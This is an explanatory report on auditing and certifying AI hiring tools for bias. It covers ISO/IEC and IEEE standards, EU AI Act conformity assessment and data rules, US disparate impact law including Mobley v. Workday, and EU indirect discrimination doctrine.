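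ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set objectives for its AI, assess the risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must then act on the results, audit itself and correct its failures. An annex lists controls for matters such as data quality and testing. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out. Another annex lists fairness as an objective the organisation may want to consider.

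Suppose the vendor's own assessment finds that women get interviews at 0.7 times the men's rate. Its managers record the figure, judge that customers can handle the risk by reviewing borderline applications, and schedule a new test for the spring. An auditor who finds this properly documented may well certify the vendor, because the standard contains no minimum impact ratio. The auditor could refuse if the vendor had never considered the effect on women, or had promised a test and not carried it out.

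The certificate is thus some evidence that the vendor looks for bias and keeps records of what it finds. A later bias auditor will benefit from those records, particularly the logs of software versions and settings, which many companies lack. It leaves most of what an applicant would ask unanswered:

- whether the scope of the certificate includes the team that built the screener;
- whether the certifier's auditors, who work from samples, looked at the screener;
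- which groups the vendor compared, and what it found;
- what happens at the supermarket chain, which sets its own cutoff and has its own applicants.

In 2025, ISO and IEC published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds requirements specific to AI, such as what audit teams need to know about the technology. This should prevent firms with no knowledge of AI from certifying machine learning companies. But certifiers still audit the management system, so they are not required to calculate an impact ratio.

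### Standards on bias itself

Some standards do deal directly with bias. None of the three main ones sets a threshold that a system must meet.

ISO/IEC TR 24027 explains where bias comes from and describes ways to measure it, including several of the conflicting measures discussed earlier. It is a technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements, so nobody can fail it. An auditor could still take a definition from it. The AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists the European edition.

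ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, focuses on treating bias rather than measuring it. It covers how to address unwanted bias in systems that use machine learning for classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), which matches a description in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. A résumé screener that scores applicants falls within this scope. Because the standard addresses "unwanted" bias, somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable.

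IEEE 7003, the *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, focuses on process. Developers identify who could be affected, examine whether their data represent those people, assess the risks, and record their decisions in a "bias profile". An auditor could check whether the profile exists and whether the developers followed it, but the developers would have set the limit on acceptable bias themselves.

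This restraint is understandable, because a single threshold for hiring, lending and medical diagnosis would be wrong for at least some of them, and committees of engineers have no special authority to choose it. But the restraint also means that a company can follow all three documents and still have no external number by which to judge its screener.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

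The European Union's AI Act goes further by making some of this compulsory. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its *provider*, usually the developer, must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which means showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the assessing depends on the system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
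| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied approved standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The outside bodies are called *notified bodies* because national authorities notify the European Commission of their appointment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that notified bodies currently deal with only one of the uses in Annex III, biometric systems.

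In the EU, the vendor of a résumé screener assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark. A buyer who sees the mark might assume that an independent expert has tested the screener for bias, when quite possibly nobody outside the company has examined it. New York has stricter requirements for independence than the EU.

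Lam and colleagues cite an argument by Mökander and colleagues that these conformity assessments should count as auditing. The argument is persuasive for assessments by notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider. They can examine the data used to train and test a system, and must run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before reapplying. A vendor that checks its own screener, however thoroughly, does not meet the independence condition in the definition of a bias audit.

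The Act does better than the New York law on coverage. A vendor whose tool is on the Annex III list may decide that it poses no significant risk and is exempt. The vendor must still document that decision and register the tool, though the 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry. In New York, an employer that considers its tool exempt does not have to record that decision.

The amendments also change who picks the notified body when the EU's AI Office supervises a system that needs outside assessment, such as one built on the provider's own general-purpose model. In these cases, the Commission picks the body and the provider pays, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This removes the provider's choice of assessor, as random assignment did in Gujarat. The change will affect few systems and no ordinary hiring tools.

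### The Act's rules on data and bias

Article 10 sets out the main duties on bias. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The data must also suit the setting where customers will use the system.

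The Act does not define "sufficiently" or "appropriate" in numbers. If half of the supermarket's applicants are women but a tenth of the résumés used to train its screener came from women, most people would call the data unrepresentative, yet the Act sets no minimum share. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, argues that the Act in effect outsources many of its difficult normative questions to standards bodies, including how to assess and reduce bias.

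A provider usually needs to know people's race to look for racial bias, but European data protection law tightly restricts such data. It belongs to the *special categories* of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A new Article 4a in the amended Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use these categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can compare men with women without relying on this exception.

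The permission applies only if the provider cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must restrict reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, limit and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

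Two of these conditions could hinder an outside audit. On a strict reading, "other parties" includes an independent auditor, who then could not recalculate an impact ratio from applicants' records. A contractor acting on the provider's instructions may be in a different position, but the article is unclear on this. The safest arrangement is probably remote analysis, with the auditor receiving only group totals. Deletion could also hinder surveillance, because a certifier who returns after two years may find nothing left to check. The vendor should therefore keep anonymous counts for each group and version.

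A paired test with invented résumés needs no sensitive data about real people, but it can miss adverse impact completely. A provider therefore has a good argument that it needs the real records too, and that it meets the condition about other data.

Before the amendments, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. Article 4a extends it to providers of other AI systems and to *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems, where the possible bias could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. The supermarket chain can now rely on it to test the screener on its own applicants, but the article does not require this.

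### The delay and the missing standard

The duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the regulation that followed set the dates in the table above. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Article 4a already applies, so companies can begin testing before they have to comply.

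A vendor that lawfully sells a type of screener before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The standards matter because they can give providers a *presumption of conformity*. Once the Commission has reviewed a European standard and listed it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard under the Act has been listed. The Commission listed that standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, according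 to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements on quality management, but not with those on bias.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a working draft that went out in March for a five-week consultation. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July, and the Parliament's researchers reported in October that every standard except the one on quality management was unfinished.

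DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards institute's page on the project, describes a planned scope that includes concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Providers and deployers would therefore define at least part of what counts as unwanted. The scope neither promises nor rules out a threshold.

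The committee is also under pressure to hurry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the public enquiry. Any comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts include the one on bias, and that critics think the shortcut weakens consensus. At its public enquiry, the quality management draft failed its vote and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). If the bias draft attracts objections on that scale and still wins approval, companies could spend years following a text with known faults.

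On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open. This is likely to interest more people for a standard on bias than for most technical standards, because a bias standard will influence which differences between groups companies may tolerate.

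If the standard is not ready by December 2027, providers will still have to comply with Article 10 and justify their own methods. The Commission can write *common specifications* as a substitute for the standard.

### Should audits grow into certification?

One argument for certification is that it could address the weaknesses of New York's audits. A certification scheme could set the audit method in a standard, have an accreditor inspect the auditors, and withdraw certificates from tools that no longer meet the criteria. Lam and colleagues' criterion audit already includes some of these features and ends with a certificate, but they acknowledge that AI auditing still lacks agreed standards and official certification bodies.

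The objection is that certifying systems before anyone has settled how to measure bias gives false comfort. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A certificate reduces a complicated assessment to a yes.
2. Buyers and applicants will take that yes to mean that the system is unbiased.
3. No standard defines an acceptable level of bias, and the common measures conflict.
4. So the certifier either examines only the company's processes or relies on a contested measure that few readers will notice, and in both cases people believe more than the certifier has shown.

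The second step is a prediction about readers. Harver's overstated summary of its pymetrics audit is some evidence for it, because if a vendor can exaggerate a detailed report that much, a one-page certificate will be even easier to misread.

The fourth step is weaker, because a certifier can attest to something narrow. For example, a certifier could attest that version 3.2 of the screener, at a cutoff of 60, advanced women at no less than 0.8 times the men's rate among 2026 applicants for store-manager jobs. People would only have to agree on a measure for that decision, not on what fairness is. Waiting also has a drawback, since vendors will advertise their tools as fair whether or not a certification scheme exists.

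The objection therefore rules out a general mark for "unbiased AI", and it is a good reason to be wary of anyone who presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of equal treatment. It does not apply to a product certificate that states the measure, threshold, version and population, which would be much like a good audit finding with an expiry date.

### A screener retrained after its certificate

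Retraining is hard for both audits and certification to handle. Suppose that in January the supermarket's screener advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.99. In June the vendor retrains it on newer data. It then advances 500 of the next 1,000 men but only 350 of the next 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70 with an interval of 0.63 to 0.78. Because that whole interval is below four-fifths, chance is unlikely to explain why the ratio is too.

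A one-off audit from January still accurately describes the old model. Under Local Law 144, the chain could probably keep relying on it until the following January.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid too. At the next surveillance visit, the auditors might ask whether the vendor followed its own procedure for changing a model. If the vendor skipped the bias test it had promised, they should record a failure. If it ran the test, got 0.70 and documented its decision to release the model anyway, they might have no objection. The auditors can catch carelessness this way, but only after some months, and they may miss the bias.

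A product certificate tied to one version lapses when the vendor retrains the model, as it should. But a vendor that retrains every month would need twelve assessments a year to stay certified, and might retrain less often to avoid them, even when the new model would be fairer.

The EU AI Act tries to find a middle course between these. It requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The Act therefore gives some guidance on such changes, contrary to Sharma and Molamohammadi's complaint about regulations, but they are right about the practical difficulty. To decide whether retraining affected compliance with the rules on bias, the vendor needs to know how much bias is too much, and Article 10 gives no figure. The vendor of a hiring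 tool also makes this decision about its own product. If the screener was on the market before December 2027, the vendor has a further incentive to argue that new training data do not change the "design", because the duties would then not apply at all.

The exemption for planned changes suggests a better arrangement. The original certificate could cover monthly retraining, provided every new model passes a fixed test before release. The vendor would run a stored set of recent applications through the new model, calculate the ratio at each customer's cutoff, and keep the old model if any part of the confidence interval fell below 0.8. The retrained screener would have failed in June, before it rejected anyone, as long as the stored applicants resembled the new ones. The certifier could spend its yearly visit repeating a random sample of these tests and comparing their results with those from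 real applicants.

This works only if somebody has already chosen the measure and the threshold, which the existing standards leave open. It also needs a scheme that does not yet exist. According to Portail Qualité, both ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, and the European framework prEN 18285 were still under development in July 2026.

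## How an audit compares with compliance with discrimination law

An employer can lose a discrimination case after publishing a good bias audit, and can win one even with a very poor impact ratio. Courts use some of the same statistics as auditors, but they also consider why the employer uses the tool and whether the employer had a better option.

US employment law recognizes two main types of discrimination claim, disparate treatment and disparate impact. One of the 15 enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues examined concerned iTutor, which settled allegations that its recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule would be disparate treatment, and an auditor could recognize the problem without an impact ratio. In a disparate impact case, the worker doesn't have to prove intent, and an auditor's selection rates are much more relevant.

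### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The federal statute, Title VII, divides a disparate impact case into steps, which NWLC's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), a primer from a women's rights group, summarises for workers. A typical bias audit covers only part of the first one:

| Step | Who must prove it | What a bias audit usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes adverse impact | The worker | Selection rates and impact ratios, but little on the cause |
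| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Nothing, unless the auditor also studied validity |
| Another practice would meet the employer's needs with less impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it | The worker | Nothing, unless the auditor compared several versions of the tool |

Suppose a rejected applicant sues the supermarket chain over its retrained screener, which had an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally want evidence that a disparity is both statistically and practically significant and that the challenged practice caused it. The applicant's expert might therefore use a regression to estimate how much of the gap remains among people with similar experience and education.

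The chain could reply that the men who applied had more experience running shops. That wouldn't end the case, because the screener gives experience its weight. If that weight causes the gap, the chain has to justify the weight.

At the second step, the chain needs evidence of validity, which a Local Law 144 audit does not contain. One example would be a link between the scores of the managers the chain hired and their stores' later results.

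The applicant can still win at the third step by showing that the chain had a less discriminatory alternative. Machine learning makes such alternatives more plausible, because developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*. If the vendor trained 20 models that predicted store results equally well, with impact ratios from 0.70 to 0.91, and released the one at 0.70 because nobody had compared the ratios, the other 19 would be strong evidence for the applicant.

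Finding an alternative without the vendor's help is much harder. Chien and colleagues report that existing methods either sacrifice accuracy or require resource-intensive searches with no guarantee of finding the best trade-off. The alternative may also simply be a different cutoff. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate real teaching applicants, white applicants had an advantage at a cutoff of 4, a disadvantage at 5, and almost no advantage at 3. These estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who reported only one cutoff would have missed the pattern.

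### Why the four-fifths rule does not decide a case

Passing the four-fifths rule is no defence. If a tool has a ratio of 0.90 over many thousands of applicants, a court could still ask the employer to justify the gap. The rule is irrelevant in a disparate treatment case. An employer that deducts a point from every woman's score discriminates even if the ratio stays at 0.95.

Good overall figures don't excuse an unfair step either. The Supreme Court decided this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which concerned promotions to supervisor in a state welfare agency. Candidates had to pass a written test before the agency would consider them further:

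| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the claim should fail because Black candidates did better than white candidates in the final promotions. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to a Black candidate who had failed an unjustified test.

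The supermarket chain therefore couldn't defend an unequal screener by pointing out that its recruiters later favoured women. A vendor's average over many employers is an even weaker defence, because it doesn't describe the process the applicant went through. But the applicant usually has to identify the step that caused the harm. Title VII makes an exception if the applicant can show that the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could matter for software that combines hundreds of features into one score.

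Failing the four-fifths rule is not in itself a violation of Title VII, because the gap in selection rates may be due to chance or the employer may be able to justify the practice. New York's published audits can't show how many employers have broken Title VII, because the impact ratios they report relate only to the first step of a claim, which is showing that a practice has a disparate impact.

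### Changing a tool because of its results

The way an employer corrects a low ratio can expose it to a disparate treatment claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. On the captain's exam, 64 per cent of the white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 per cent of both the Black and the Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results of both exams. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

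They won by five votes to four. The Supreme Court held that an employer who takes such a race-conscious step to avoid disparate impact liability needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable. A large statistical gap was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

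Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. This rules out the simplest fix for the chain's screener, adding points to women's scores. It also rules out giving each race its own cutoff, which is one way to bring error rates closer together.

If the vendor finds that the screener deducts points for career breaks, and that breaks don't predict how well people run a store, it can more safely remove the deduction for everyone. The vendor used the audit's results by sex to find the problem, but the new rule doesn't depend on sex. A harder case is a model whose developers use sex during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, even though the finished model doesn't receive sex as an input. Chien and colleagues cite scholars who disagree about whether systems that take account of race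 amount to unlawful disparate treatment.

The chain also has a better legal position if it compares models before the screener has scored anyone. The New Haven firefighters had studied for months and already had their results, but the Court said in the same decision that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The chain therefore has a practical reason to audit before release, although the auditor will have to check again with real applicants.

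The risk of a disparate treatment claim may have grown in 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

### How an audit can help or hurt its owner in court

A good audit can show that a tool had little adverse impact on the people who applied for the disputed job. If the auditor also examined validity and alternatives, the audit can help with the later steps. The investigation of Apple's credit card shows the value of good records. After customers complained of sex discrimination, the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and the bank could identify the factors behind each complainant's result, such as income, debts or missed payments. A regression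 analysis also indicated that the lending policy did not produce disparate impacts. The department found no unlawful discrimination.

The same kind of record can also help the applicant. If the chain's audit showed a ratio of 0.70 in June and the chain kept using the screener unchanged until December, the applicant has evidence for the first step and proof that the chain knew about the disparity. If the audit also described a fairer model that worked equally well, it provides much of the evidence for the third step. A jury may view an employer that ignored its own auditor unfavorably, although knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

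Companies try to limit this danger through *legal privilege*. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. A company may have its lawyers hire the analyst, so that the analysis becomes part of their advice. The protection has limits:

- It covers the communication and not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company cannot hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. The applicant can still demand the screener's logs and have another expert calculate the ratio.
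- It does not cover what the company publishes, such as a Local Law 144 summary.
- A company that relies on a privileged audit in its defence will usually have to disclose related material, including the parts that hurt it.

Privilege also conflicts with an auditor's independence, since a consultant who works confidentially for the company's lawyers has no freedom to publish.

If the chain did not test, it would avoid creating an embarrassing document, but it would still be liable for any unlawful impact. An opposing expert could calculate the ratio from the same records years later, when more applicants would have been rejected and the possible damages would be larger.

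### What legal investigators need

Academic researchers often begin with a complete dataset and a chosen measure of fairness. Chien and colleagues found that investigators in real cases seldom have either. Companies may provide incomplete information because their documentation is poor or they are withholding some of what they have. Investigators may have to use fragments of code and old logs to work out which version of a model made a decision three years earlier. Chien and colleagues want researchers to develop methods for these conditions and to establish the minimum set of records an audit needs.

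Missing demographic data can affect who takes part in a case as well as what the statistics show. When Allstate settled claims that its insurance pricing discriminated by race, it had no record of its policyholders' race and so could not notify the people the settlement might cover. By contrast, US law requires mortgage lenders to report data on their lending, so applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a federal agency's research based on those public figures. Employers have no similar duty to publish data on job applicants.

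Biased inputs can also pass from one system to another. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant screening score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers. They argued that the score relied on credit histories shaped by past disadvantage and did not account for the voucher's guarantee of monthly rent. An auditor who reported only selection rates would have missed the second argument, which is about relevance. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders.

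Investigators sometimes have to invent a measure to suit the system. After the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements, the settlement required the company to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and the people who saw it. The parties agreed to estimate race from names and addresses with a privacy-enhanced version of the BISG method. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. That amount is trivial for a company of its size, and the changes to its software were probably more important.

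These cases are a better guide to what investigators look for than to what courts will accept. Chien and colleagues do not claim that their list of 15 actions is complete, and several ended in settlements, which do not establish whether the allegations were true.

### Federal law since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact theory against employers, but the statute has not changed. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to make disparate impact claims a low priority, as JURIST reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the theory.

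The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued in June 2026, went further. It concludes that the law, properly understood, forbids only practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". To justify a practice, an employer would need to show only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. An employer could argue that an AI screener deserves the same presumption, but a score from software trained on past hiring decisions is not obviously comparable to an aptitude test.

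The opinion also requires the worker to prove more than Title VII's text does. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the worker must show that the practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative. Title VII's text makes the alternative a separate way to win, so the worker doesn't need one if the employer fails to justify the practice.

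The main argument for the opinion is that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers into making decisions by race. To avoid an expensive lawsuit, an employer may well aim for equal numbers instead of defending a useful test, and *Ricci* shows that this can happen. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson disagree with the opinion. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose. Their point about proof is strong, since an employer wins despite unequal results if it can justify its test and has no better alternative to adopt. But the cost of proving this in court can still create the pressure that the opinion describes.

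The opinion is not a court ruling, and *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that workers can still bring private claims under Title VII and claims under state law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it by withdrawing guidelines.

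Withdrawal would still have practical effects because, as National Law Review explains, the Uniform Guidelines also set out how employers can show that a test with adverse impact is job-related. Without them, employers and auditors would have to rely more on court decisions and professional standards for validation. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects the change to have limited practical effect on private employers.

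### State rules

California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decision systems in employment that took effect on 1 October 2025. The rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a worker's discrimination claim and the employer's defence, but they do not require employers to test their tools. A court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them.

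These factors favour an audit that matches the disputed decisions. A two-year-old audit of another job, or one that found a ratio of 0.70 and led to no changes, would carry little weight for the employer and might help the worker. The rules also give employers more reason to disclose audits, because an employer that keeps its only audit privileged has no testing to show the court. Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, which should help both sides reconstruct what happened.

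Illinois has also changed its civil rights law, which since January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Workers there therefore do not depend on how federal agencies interpret Title VII.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they followed its procedures. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the dispute over the law continued. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what companies must do now.

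### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched US case tests whether job applicants can hold the vendor of an AI hiring tool responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

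In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because it is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

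Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to refuse those classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings, shows how much of the dispute is about evidence:

| What the applicants need to show | Records that could help | Workday's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The software scored or screened them | Logs for each application | No evidence of this for the great majority of the 15,000 |
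| A particular feature disadvantaged their group | Scores, software versions and demographic data | Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them |
| Older applicants did worse | Ages, or clues such as graduation dates | The data contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age |
| The scores led to rejections | What recruiters did with each scored application | Recruiters decide whom to reject, and the expert gave no opinion on causation |
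| Workday acted for the employers | Contracts, settings and recruiters' instructions | A court would have to judge this job by job |

The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will naturally report rejections. A more informative test would compare selection rates for all applicants, by age and race, at employers with and without the feature, allowing for differences between their jobs.

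The applicants may face a conflict over whether to analyze results by position. To sue as a group, they need to show that the software affected them in a similar way. Results for each position are better evidence of what happened to an individual, but if the gaps differ widely between positions, Workday can use those results to argue that the court should not decide the claims together.

A Local Law 144 audit would settle little of this. It doesn't cover age or disability, and an audit of Workday's customers as a whole would not show which of the 15,000 people the software had scored.

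### European Union law

The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. EU law calls the counterpart of disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The employer must therefore address less harmful alternatives as part of its justification, whereas under Title VII the worker must prove that one exists.

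The Court of Justice decides case by case how large a disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that these figures alone did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. An auditor who reported only whether each year's ratio was above 0.8 would miss such a persistent gap.

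Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU discrimination law is too flexible for developers to turn into a single test for software. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how serious the harm is and whether the employer has a good reason. As a result, a company can't know in advance which gap in outcomes between groups a court would accept.

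"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes giving judges a common set of statistics, based on *conditional demographic disparity*, to inform their decisions. The auditor compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected. If a supermarket chain accepts 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview, women make up 44 per cent of those accepted and 55 per cent of those rejected. The auditor then repeats the comparison among similar applicants, such as those who applied for the same job, and averages the results. Judges would still have to decide whether grouping applicants in this way was legitimate and whether the remaining gap was justified.

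Under EU law, an employer's secrecy can also count against it. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could consider an employer's complete refusal to disclose it when deciding whether to presume discrimination.
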